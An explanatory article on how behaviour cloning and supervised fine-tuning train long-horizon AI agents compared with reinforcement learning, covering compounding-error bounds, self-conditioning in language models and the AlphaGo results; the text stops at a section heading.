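# Learning long tasks by imitating experts one step at a time

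## What does it mean to learn a long task by copying an expert one step at a time?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of someone else doing it. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, an engineer records the situations an expert faced and what the expert did in each one, then trains a model to predict the expert's action from the situation. The model never receives a score for how the task turned out. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to work Dean Pomerleau published in 1991 and describe it as closely related to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the ordinary way of adapting a language model to a set of example texts.

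Developers now use SFT to train AI agents, which are language models that operate software over dozens of steps. The expert may be a person but is often a stronger model, called a teacher. The main alternative is reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the system makes its own attempts, and training raises the probability of actions that led to high reward. Coding agents are typically trained by imitation first and then by RL, so working out what each contributed takes some care.

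### A coding agent at work

Suppose someone reports that a Python library crashes when its date parser receives an empty string. A coding agent gets the report (the "issue") and a copy of the library's code. In the set-up that Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, built, the model writes a short thought and one command at each step. The surrounding program runs the command and adds its output to the text that the model reads next. There are commands to search the code, to open a file in a window of at most 100 lines, and to replace a range of lines. If an edit breaks the syntax, the editor discards it and shows the model the error. A short run might go like this:

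1. Search for `parse_date`; the output names two files.
2. Open `dates.py`; the output shows the function.
3. Replace three lines; the output shows the new version.
4. Run the tests; they pass.
5. Submit.

Each thought with its command is an *action*, and each output is an *observation*. The *state* is, strictly, the condition of the whole computer: file contents, command history, results so far. The agent never reads all of that. It reads the history, meaning the issue plus every action and observation up to now, and Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, simply define the state as that history. A *policy* is a rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next action, a definition that Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give for agents in general. Here the policy is the language model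 itself. The full record of a run is a *trajectory*. With $x$ for the issue, $a_t$ for the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ for the observation that follows it, a run of $T$ steps reads

$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T),$$

and its length in steps, $T$, is the *horizon*.

Five steps is short for this kind of work. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had two teacher models attempt thousands of issues, and most of the successful runs took between 20 and 60 steps. To succeed, the agent's change has to pass both the tests that reproduce the bug and the tests that check that what worked before still works. A single failure in either group means a reward of zero, so even a run of fifty steps gets only one pass-or-fail result for the whole run.

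### The behaviour-cloning loss

Behaviour cloning does without that bit. It needs a collection of expert trajectories, and it minimises

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{expert}} \left[ \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid h_t) \right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights, $a^*_t$ for the expert's action at step $t$, and $h_t$ for the history the expert had at that step. If the model gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, the loss for that step is 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

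The history in this formula is always the expert's. If the student would have opened the wrong file at step 2, that error adds to the loss at step 2, but step 3 still starts from the expert's history, with the right file open. When the student works alone, it has to continue from whatever it has done so far. Whether small errors then grow is the subject of a separate theory.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an action such as "open `dates.py`" with its thought may run to a hundred of them. The probability of the action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its negative logarithm is a sum over tokens, as Li and colleagues write it out. That turns behaviour cloning into ordinary next-token training on one long text, except that the expert did not write all of the text. Test logs, file contents and the issue itself sit between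 the actions. The usual remedy is a *loss mask*, a number $m_i$ that is 1 for tokens the expert wrote and 0 for all others:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_i m_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

*TriPhysBench* (2026) uses this form, which averages within each trajectory. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) sums over the expert's tokens without dividing, so a long trajectory weighs more than a short one. In both, the model still sees the masked text. The student reads the contents of `dates.py` before predicting the edit, but the loss doesn't include predictions of the file's contents. Training also doesn't require live tools. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) describes replaying stored tool outputs during fine-tuning instead.

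A model that learns to predict tool outputs might start inventing them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats masking as non-negotiable for that reason, giving the example of a web agent that makes up page contents and confirmation screens. The one direct test of the convention is *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned small models on 50,000 command-line trajectories, once with the usual mask and once with the observations included in the loss. Observations made up about 45% of the tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 4.5% in a single attempt with the mask and 4.4% without it. This suggests that training on outputs isn't ruinous in itself, though it may matter that the program around a terminal agent always supplies the real output, so the model has no occasion to make one up.

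The difference appeared after RL. At 4 billion parameters, the model fine-tuned without the mask reached 7.2%, against 5.6% with the mask. At 8 billion, the model without the mask did slightly worse with one attempt per task (11.0% against 12.3%) and better with sixteen (27.0% against 23.6%). These gaps are only two or three standard errors wide, so they don't settle whether the mask helps. Perhaps more interesting here, the standard masked training, which teaches only the expert's actions, left the models worse at predicting the terminal output those actions produce than they were before any fine-tuning.

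### What reinforcement learning does with the same steps

RL starts from the outcome. In its simplest form it maximises the expected reward of the student's own trajectories,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)],$$

and the direction in which it moves the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \right].$$

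Behaviour cloning and RL both use the term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the change in parameters that would make an action more likely. Behaviour cloning computes it for the expert's actions and always multiplies it by the same positive constant, while RL computes it for the student's own actions and multiplies it by the result of the whole trajectory.

The multiplier is usually an *advantage*, the reward compared with some baseline. Song and colleagues let the model attempt each issue four times and subtract the average reward of the other three attempts from each attempt's reward. Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage as its multiplier.

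A shortened version of the date-parser task has three steps: open a file, edit it, and submit. The expert opens `dates.py`, and the student gives that action a probability of 0.6. The behaviour cloning loss at step 1 is therefore −log 0.6, or 0.51. Nothing at steps 2 and 3 changes this loss, so it would still be 0.51 if the expert's edit were wrong.

For RL, imagine four attempts by the student, one of them successful.

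| Attempt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Reward after step 3 | Weight on step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | opens `dates.py` | correct edit | 1 | +1 |
| B | opens `dates.py` | faulty edit | 0 | −1/3 |
| C | opens `cli.py` | useless edit | 0 | −1/3 |
| D | opens `cli.py` | useless edit | 0 | −1/3 |

Attempt B took the right action at step 1, but training still makes that action less likely because the edit failed later. The weights favor the right first action only when summed across attempts, which gives +2/3 for opening `dates.py` and −2/3 for opening `cli.py`. Working out which early action was responsible for a late result is the *credit assignment* problem. With fifty steps instead of three, the averaging takes far more attempts.

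RL can also be made short-sighted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes ordinary RL as choosing the action that maximises the present reward plus all expected later rewards, each multiplied by a power of a discount factor γ. Setting γ to 0 leaves only the present reward. In the coding example, step 1 then scores exactly zero whichever file the agent opens, because the tests count only at the end. The agent would therefore learn nothing from the tests about where to look for the bug.

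If training is to score each step by itself, someone has to supply a score that already accounts for the later steps. Farquhar and colleagues have an overseer rate how promising each action looks. Behaviour cloning uses the expert's action as the standard. Jiang and colleagues point out that SFT can be rewritten as RL with a reward of zero for any output that differs from the expert's and one divided by the model's own probability for an exact match. This rewards agreement with the expert at the current step, so in step 1 above, opening `dates.py` earns 1/0.6, about 1.67, and opening `cli.py` earns nothing.

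### Three things that "myopic" can describe

"Myopic" can describe the training signal, the model's internal computation, or the agent's behaviour, and one of these can be myopic when another is not. People often call this kind of training myopic and then assume that the trained system is myopic too.

Behaviour cloning scores each action only by comparing it with the expert's action at that step, not by what followed, so its training signal is myopic. This assumes that nobody selected the trajectories by their outcome. Song and colleagues, like many developers, discard the failed ones first, so outcomes do have some influence on the signal. The Alignment Forum essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses the more exact term "consequence-blind". The training text is fixed in advance, so the student's prediction at step 1 can't change the text at step 2, and the student gains nothing by choosing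 actions that would make later ones easier to predict.

A myopic training signal can still reward a model for thinking about the future, because doing so helps it make the present prediction. In the essay's chess example, working out how the opponent will reply helps a model predict a strong player's move.

A second route is through the architecture. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, stores intermediate results at every position in the text, and later positions read them. During training, an error at step 3 therefore also adjusts the computation at step 1. This doesn't change the score of the action at step 1, but it can teach the model to prepare, while reading the issue, something it will need thirty steps later. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this pre-caching. They measured it by training some transformers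 so that later errors could not adjust earlier computation.

They first used an artificial task in which the right answer sometimes depended on a calculation over the ten previous inputs. Ordinary transformers reached losses between 0.003 and 0.096. The transformers with the cut connection stayed between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero would have scored 1.26. The results on natural text were less clear. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, showed little pre-caching, but they found more of it in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The Alignment Forum essay reports the same trend from informal experiments on models between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but it gives no figures, and its author cautions against relying on those experiments. All of these models are far smaller than the agents of 2026. If pre-caching continues to increase with size, those agents do a good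 deal of it, but that is an extrapolation.

*ACC* (2026) points out that most terms in the SFT loss concern local choices, such as which command comes next, and few require combining evidence from distant steps. It also argues that because the mask hides tool outputs from the loss, a model "never learns to integrate evidence scattered across multiple turns", but that seems too strong. If the expert's edit at step 30 depends on a line that appeared at step 4, the student can predict the edit well only by using that line, so the loss at step 30 trains it to do so. The same paper acknowledges that masked tokens receive this indirect signal.

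Of the three, behaviour is the easiest to get wrong. Farquhar and colleagues note that myopically trained agents can still follow policies that work over long stretches, much as next-token training yields coherent paragraphs. For example, an expert might write a small failing test at step 2, before touching the code, and run it at step 40 to check the fix. A student that copies both steps behaves like an agent with a plan spanning 38 steps, although no score in its training connected the two. Another student might learn to write the test but not to run it. A developer would have to run experiments to find out which student training produced, because the loss function does not determine it.

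The loss function does not include outcomes, so any foresight that fine-tuning adds must come from the expert's choices. (The model also has some foresight from pretraining, which was itself next-token prediction, mostly on text people had written.) Leike and colleagues similarly say that demonstrations leave credit assignment to the person who gives them, and therefore typically do not lead to strongly superhuman performance. For example, the expert has already found out that searching before editing helps, but the student receives only that conclusion, one action at a time. When the teacher is a language model, the student receives more than this suggests, because each action includes written reasoning that the student also learns to produce. The rest depends on how much competence at long tasks the student can gain this way.

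## Do small copying errors grow over a long task?

Suppose a student picks the expert's action 99.9% of the time on the expert's histories. Working alone on the date-parser task, it might still open `cli.py` at step 1, where the expert always opened `dates.py`. Every later history then begins with a choice that appears in no training trajectory, and a low training loss doesn't limit the error rate on those histories. This gap between the situations in the training data and those the learner's own actions lead to is usually called *covariate shift*.

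Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that covariate shift can make the loss grow with the square of the task's length. Later researchers found settings where the loss grows much more slowly and others where it grows much faster.

### The quadratic bound

Give each step a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the agent wastes the step and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the student disagrees with the expert at step $t$ of an expert trajectory, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these chances over all $T$ steps. Until the student slips, it is in a situation that the expert would also have reached, so the chance that its first slip comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. In the worst case it then wastes that step and all the remaining ones, which makes $T-t+1$ steps. Adding up over every possible time of the first slip gives

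$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; \epsilon T^2.$$

Take $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$. If the chance of a slip is the same at every step, the expected loss depends on how long the student needs to repair a slip:

| | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Student never repairs a slip | 4.9 steps lost | 18.8 steps lost |
| Each slip costs ten steps | about 1 | about 2 |
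| Student repairs each slip at once | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss in the top row but only doubles it in the others. The formula allows a loss of up to 10 steps at $T = 100$, about twice the 4.9 in the table, because it fixes only the average error rate. The student could have a 10% chance of a slip at step 1 and no chance of one afterwards, and a slip at step 1 can lose all 100 steps.

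Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems really do show quadratic growth. One example, which they take from Kääriäinen, is a model that predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. In training it always sees the correct previous item and errs with probability $\epsilon$. In use it sees its own previous output, and the expected number of mistakes becomes

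$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

With the same numbers as before, that is 4.7 mistakes per 100 items, against 0.1 in training.

Ross and colleagues also give a bound of $uT\epsilon$, which grows only linearly. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For an agent that has opened the wrong file, $u$ is a step or two. For one that has deleted the only copy of some data, it can be as large as $T$. But in this bound $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the *student's* states, which behaviour cloning neither measures nor trains. So it isn't enough that the expert could easily repair the mistake, since the student has to know how to do so as well. (DAgger, a method in which the expert labels the situations that the student reaches, gets its linear bound by training on those states.)

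### The argument that language models are doomed

The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a related argument about language models in a slide deck of March 2023, which includes a slide with the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". A language model is autoregressive in that it writes each token after reading the ones it has already written. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course for good. Then the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens stays on course is

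$$(1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 100$ this is about 37%. With $n = 1{,}000$ it is about 0.004%.

The arithmetic is right, so the argument depends on its assumptions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state similar assumptions for their own analysis in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*: the chance of an error is constant and independent from step to step, and the model never corrects itself. The assumption about correction matters most. If the model repairs a share $r$ of its slips, only the unrepaired ones cause failure, and the formula becomes $(1-e(1-r))^n$. Repairing 90% of slips raises the chance of success over 100 tokens from 37% to about 90%.

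The success rate also depends on whether errors are independent. Suppose the model makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 2% of tokens wrong in the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but the model now finishes 57% of the 100-token tasks without an error. At the same average error rate, the success rate is higher whenever errors are concentrated in the harder tasks. But if errors become more likely as a run goes on, the success rate is lower than the early error rate would predict.

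The value of $e$ for a real model is also unclear. An agent run of 50 steps with 100 tokens each has 5,000 tokens. If 1% of those tokens were fatal errors, almost no run would succeed, yet the teachers in *SWE-Master* completed many runs of about that length. To succeed half of the time over 5,000 tokens, a model can make a fatal error on at most about one token in 7,000. This rate can't be calculated from next-token accuracy, because most differences from an expert's tokens are harmless, such as a different variable name or a search that finds the same file by another route.

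Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around and ask how long a task the model can complete with probability $s$, if it gets each step right with probability $p$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For $s = 0.5$, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 138, and raising it from 99.9% to 99.95% lengthens the horizon from 693 to 1,386. On a benchmark of single steps, the second gain, of 0.05 percentage points, would probably look like noise. LeCun used this formula to argue against language models, but it also implies that small improvements in their accuracy can greatly lengthen the horizon, at least while its assumptions hold.

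### Why longer tasks need not require more demonstrations

The quadratic bound holds the error rate fixed as the task gets longer. A developer is more likely to have a fixed number of expert trajectories, and longer trajectories contain more examples to learn from. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, worked out what follows for behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that language models use. For a deterministic expert, meaning one that always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that

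$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi$ is the student, and $n$ is the number of expert trajectories. $R$ is the largest total reward possible in a run, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies training can choose from, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The horizon $T$ doesn't appear in the guarantee. For a coding agent that receives a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, $R$ is 1 however long the run is.

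With a million possible policies, $\delta$ at 1% and 10,000 trajectories, the student's success rate is at most 1.5 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes five steps or five hundred. The standard analysis gives a bound larger by a factor of order $T$. These numbers illustrate the formula but don't estimate a real agent's performance, because a neural network can represent far more than a million policies.

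The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. Summing the log loss over a trajectory gives the negative logarithm of the probability that the student would take the expert's entire sequence of actions, so minimising the sum fits the distribution of complete trajectories. Foster and colleagues measure the quality of that fit with the squared *Hellinger distance*, which for distributions $P$ and $Q$ over trajectories is

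$$D^2(P,Q) = \sum_\tau \left(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2.$$

The squared distance $D^2$ is 0 if the student and the expert produce every trajectory with equal probability, and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. Roughly, it is small when someone who saw a complete run would find it hard to tell which of the two produced it. By a standard result about maximum likelihood, $D^2$ is below $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with high probability, and this bound also does not contain $T$.

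To turn this distance into a bound on reward, let $\rho$ be the chance that the student and the expert disagree at least once in a run. If they never disagree, they earn the same reward, and if they do, the student loses at most $R$, so its expected shortfall is at most $R\rho$. We can check the expert's runs for a step where the student would have acted differently, or the student's runs for a step where the expert would have. Both give the same $\rho$, because the runs are identical up to the first disagreement. Covariate shift begins only after that disagreement, and the bound already counts the full $R$ as lost in any run that has one. Since $\rho$ is at most $4D^2$, the bound follows.

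This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's result. With an error rate per step of $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$ steps, the chance of at least one slip is about 10%. If the same number of trajectories also keeps that chance at 10% when $T$ is 1,000, the error rate per step must fall to about 0.0001. Then $\epsilon T^2$ grows in proportion to $T$, while the success rate on a pass-or-fail task falls by at most 10 percentage points at either length.

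The error rate falls like this only if what the student learns at one step helps at the others. That is plausible when one network, such as a transformer, handles every step. If each step had its own policy, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $T$, and quadratic growth would return for tasks that give a reward at every step.

Language-model teachers are usually not deterministic, because developers sample their actions at random. The student then has to learn how often the teacher chooses each action, and the error in an estimated frequency shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. For such stochastic experts, the main term in Foster and colleagues' bound is of order

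$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

so halving the shortfall takes four times as many trajectories instead of twice as many. The quantity $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's prospects change with its own random choices. If the teacher varies only between equally good actions, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the faster rate comes back. With one network for all steps, the number of trajectories needed to reach a given shortfall depends on the horizon as follows:

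| | Deterministic expert | Stochastic expert |
|---|---|---|
| One pass-or-fail reward | no growth with $T$ | no growth with $T$ |
| Reward at every step | grows as $T$ | grows as $T^2$ at worst, as $T$ if no single action changes the prospects much |

Foster and colleagues tested the theory in four environments. In one, a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and in another, the student plays the Atari game BeamRider. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed the same. The walker's shortfall hardly changed with the horizon. In BeamRider it shrank as the horizon grew, and they suspect this is because longer runs contain more data.

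In the other two environments, the shortfall grew with the length of the task. It grew with the number of brackets when a small transformer had to close sequences of open brackets in the right order, and it grew slightly in a driving task with obstacles. Foster and colleagues attribute both increases to the expert, which has to be more complex when the task is longer. In support, they show that the size of the expert network's weights, a rough proxy for complexity, rose steeply in the bracket task and only a little in the driving task. This fits the theory but makes it less reassuring in practice. A fifty-step software issue probably isn't a five-step issue repeated ten times, so it may well need a more complex expert too.

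### When the student cannot represent the expert

All of this assumes that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the expert exactly, a condition called *realizability*. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving the student the same architecture as the expert. Developers who train an 8-billion-parameter model on the trajectories of a much larger one can't be sure the condition holds. It can also fail when a human expert knows something that the recorded history leaves out.

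Suppose that even the best available student disagrees with a deterministic expert on a fraction $\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$ of the expert's steps. Foster and colleagues show that behaviour cloning which simply counts disagreements then has a shortfall of order

$$RT\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + \epsilon_{\text{apx}}\right),$$

and that this is tight in general. More data reduces the first term in the brackets but leaves $\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$ where it is, and the horizon multiplies it.

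Another result for the log loss looks better because $R$ alone multiplies the brackets, but it requires a stricter measure of the mismatch, the chi-squared divergence, which compares whole trajectories. A simple case suggests that the bound still depends on the horizon through this divergence. If the best student gives the expert's action a probability of 0.999 at every step, the chi-squared divergence between their trajectories is $0.999^{-T} - 1$, which is 0.11 for 100 steps and 1.72 for 1,000. For pass-or-fail rewards, a bound above 1 guarantees nothing.

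Foster and colleagues think that behaviour cloning probably does suffer from instabilities in practice, and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain them.

### Robots and other continuous actions

A coding agent chooses among discrete tokens, so it can match the expert exactly. A robot arm's action is a list of real numbers, such as the force on each joint, which the student will almost never reproduce exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner gets within about $1/n$ of a smooth function after $n$ samples but still differs from it at least slightly at practically every new point. The chance of at least one disagreement in a run is then 1, so the bound of Foster and colleagues gives no useful guarantee. The student's performance depends instead on whether a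 small deviation shrinks or grows from step to step.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small copying errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in tasks that look harmless. In their construction, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, so the effect of a small push dies out whether or not the expert is controlling the system. They consider learning methods that return a smooth policy with no memory and no randomness (or only noise that is the same in every state). For any such method, there is a system on which running the policy for $T$ steps gives an error at least of order $1.05^T$ times the best achievable error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. The result also covers RL from recorded data if it returns this kind of policy.

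The proof rests on two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. At its core each system has a state with two coordinates, and the expert keeps one of them, call it $x$, at zero. The student therefore never sees how the expert would respond if $x$ drifted. It has to choose some response, say a correction of $k$ times $x$. With one choice of the construction's parameter, and if the student copies the expert perfectly on everything in the demonstrations, each step multiplies a small drift in $x$ by

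$$1.2 + k \;\text{ in system A}, \qquad -0.95 + k \;\text{ in system B}.$$

The drift dies out in A only if $k$ is below −0.2, and in B only if $k$ is above −0.05. No value of $k$ meets both conditions, and the demonstrations contain no information about which system the student is in. The best compromise is $k = -0.125$, which makes a drift grow by 7.5% per step in both systems, so a drift of 0.001 becomes 1.4 after 100 steps.

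The student could avoid this by doing nothing, since both systems are stable when left alone. In system A, the other coordinate pulls the drift back. The expert's action cancels that pull, which is harmless as long as the expert also corrects $x$ directly. The student copies this cancellation but can't infer the correction. Given the system's dynamics, the student could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

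Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for systems that are unstable when left alone. In their construction, the error can double at every step, whatever the algorithm and however complicated the policy.

In stable systems, some methods can limit this problem. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their hard example for 30 steps. Ordinary behaviour cloning, which minimised the squared error, drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random start, did better. Executing four or eight actions before checking the state again helped further. Sending random commands or none at all caused larger errors at first, but those errors didn't accumulate, and both ended up doing better than every trained policy. The example is designed to be difficult, so it doesn't show how often real robots face this problem.

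Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states can also help, because they show how the expert responds to small drifts. One way to get them is to add noise to the expert's actions. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that with such data, the error of plain behaviour cloning grows only polynomially with the horizon, provided that the expert's corrections keep the system stable.

### Language models after their own mistakes

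The theory leaves open whether a language model's error rate stays constant over a long run. Sinha and colleagues measured this with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the measure separates new errors from ones carried over from earlier turns.

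The tested models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

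One possible cause of the decline in accuracy is that models handle long texts less well than short ones. To separate this from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to include wrong totals at a chosen rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the first turn, but larger models lost less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, even for these very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*.

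Self-conditioning resembles covariate shift, but the proposed explanation is a bit different. In covariate shift, the student predicts the expert badly because it is in unfamiliar situations, whereas in self-conditioning the model may be predicting quite well. Ordinary text that already has many mistakes is likely to contain more, so a model that has learned to continue text plausibly should continue an error-filled record with more errors. If so, better imitation of text wouldn't fix the problem, which is consistent with the finding that using larger models didn't fix it.

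Letting the model reason first stopped earlier errors from lowering its accuracy, at least in this task. The Qwen3 models in their thinking mode, which developers trained with RL, were as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. RL may explain this, but Sinha and colleagues suggest it could also be because the set-up removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the text, and the models tend to work out each new turn without looking back at their old answers. In line with that, models without the thinking mode also improved when they saw only the most recent turns. Asking the models to check their previous totals didn't reliably help, partly because they made errors in the checking.

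Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, none of the models tested could reliably add up more than about six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these leading models of 2025, so the results are better evidence of the effect of reasoning than of current limits.

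Keeping a running sum is very different from fixing software because each step has one correct action, and the score for a whole run gives no credit for noticing an error and correcting it. Sinha and colleagues also examined another group's annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks, whose tasks are closer to that kind of work. They judged that errors caused by earlier errors contributed to about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). They based these judgments on reading the records, without rewritten histories to compare, and they acknowledge that whether a step in such a run was correct is often a matter of opinion.

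### Which conditions hold for a coding agent

In theory, a coding agent is in a fairly good position. Its actions are discrete, a single network chooses all of them, and the total reward for a run is at most 1. Many of its slips are also easy to undo. If it opens the wrong file, it can close it and open another, and it can see from a failing test that something is still wrong. The $(1-e)^n$ argument still applies to the few slips it can't undo, such as deleting data that has no backup, with $e$ as the rate of those slips alone.

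The doubtful condition is realizability. If the student is much smaller than its teacher, some error per step will remain however many trajectories the developer collects, and the growth of the loss then depends on what the student does after a mistake. If it returns to familiar situations within a few steps, the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task. If it doesn't recover, the loss can grow with the square of the length until it reaches its maximum. And if its own errors make further errors more likely, as in the running sums, an error rate measured on short tasks will underestimate the rate on long ones. The behaviour-cloning loss is not enough to distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, a developer has to let the student work alone and measure how often it errs after its own mistakes.

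## How far did imitation alone get in games and robotics?

Researchers let agents trained by imitation act on their own in games and on robots years before anyone built coding agents. In several cases they measured a system after imitation alone and again after RL. The game results are old, dating from 2016 to 2022, but they separate the two stages fairly cleanly.

### Go: predicting moves and winning games

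In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and a typical game lasts about 150 moves. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at the full game without a handicap. The team began with plain behaviour cloning, training a network to predict the human's move in 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs. On positions kept out of training, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups.

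They then trained a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. Every move in a won game got a weight of +1, and every move in a lost game got −1. After about 1.3 million games, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to imitate people. On the paper's rating scale, that is a little over one amateur rank.

Neither network looked ahead when choosing its moves. Even so, the RL network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 continuations per move. An earlier network that had learned only from human games had won 11%. Not all of that gap can be attributed to RL, because the earlier network was not the one RL started from. By the usual rating formula, a player that beat the earlier network 80% of the time would win only about a third of its games against Pachi.

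The finished AlphaGo did look ahead. It used a network to suggest which moves to examine, and the imitation network worked better for this than the stronger RL network. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one.

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues stopped training on human games in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. At each position, a search guided by the network ran 1,600 simulations. Training then moved the network's probabilities towards the moves the search had preferred, and its estimate of who was winning towards the actual result. The loss for the move probabilities has the same form as behaviour cloning, with the search as the expert. Because the search looks ahead,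 it usually picks better moves than the network would alone, and training on those moves improves the network, which then improves the next round of searching.

For comparison, they trained a second network with the same architecture to predict human moves, and built a player around it that used a similar search. This network predicted 54.3% of the moves in professional games, while the self-taught one predicted 49.0%. Yet the self-taught player was beating the one trained on human moves within 24 hours of training from scratch. After three days, it also beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0.

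Accuracy and strength can diverge like this because accuracy counts all disagreements equally. Suppose one player matches the professionals on 54 moves out of 100, but two of its other 46 moves each lose a large group of stones. Another matches them on only 49, but its other 51 moves are just as good as theirs. The first player is more accurate but will probably lose. A network's accuracy also rises when it predicts the professionals' mistakes. And when professionals choose about equally often between two good moves, no network can predict more than about half of their choices.

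The self-taught network was better at predicting the winners of the professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (These figures are from the manuscript's table, though a sentence in the text reverses the comparison.) The comparison isn't quite fair, since the human-trained network had far fewer finished games to learn from. Still, predicting the winner is probably more useful to a program that searches ahead than predicting a professional's next move.

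Accuracy in predicting human moves can be a useful measure of playing strength. In the first AlphaGo paper, small gains in accuracy went with large gains in strength, but those networks were all learning from the same people. The measure became misleading when one of the players had learned from another source.

AlphaGo Master, a sister program to AlphaGo Zero, used the same learning algorithm but started from human moves. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11, which shows that RL could reach a superhuman level in Go without human games. Master also used handcrafted features of the board, so its loss doesn't show that starting from human moves did any harm, and human games might still have been a useful head start for AlphaGo Zero.

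### StarCraft and Minecraft: what copying alone reached

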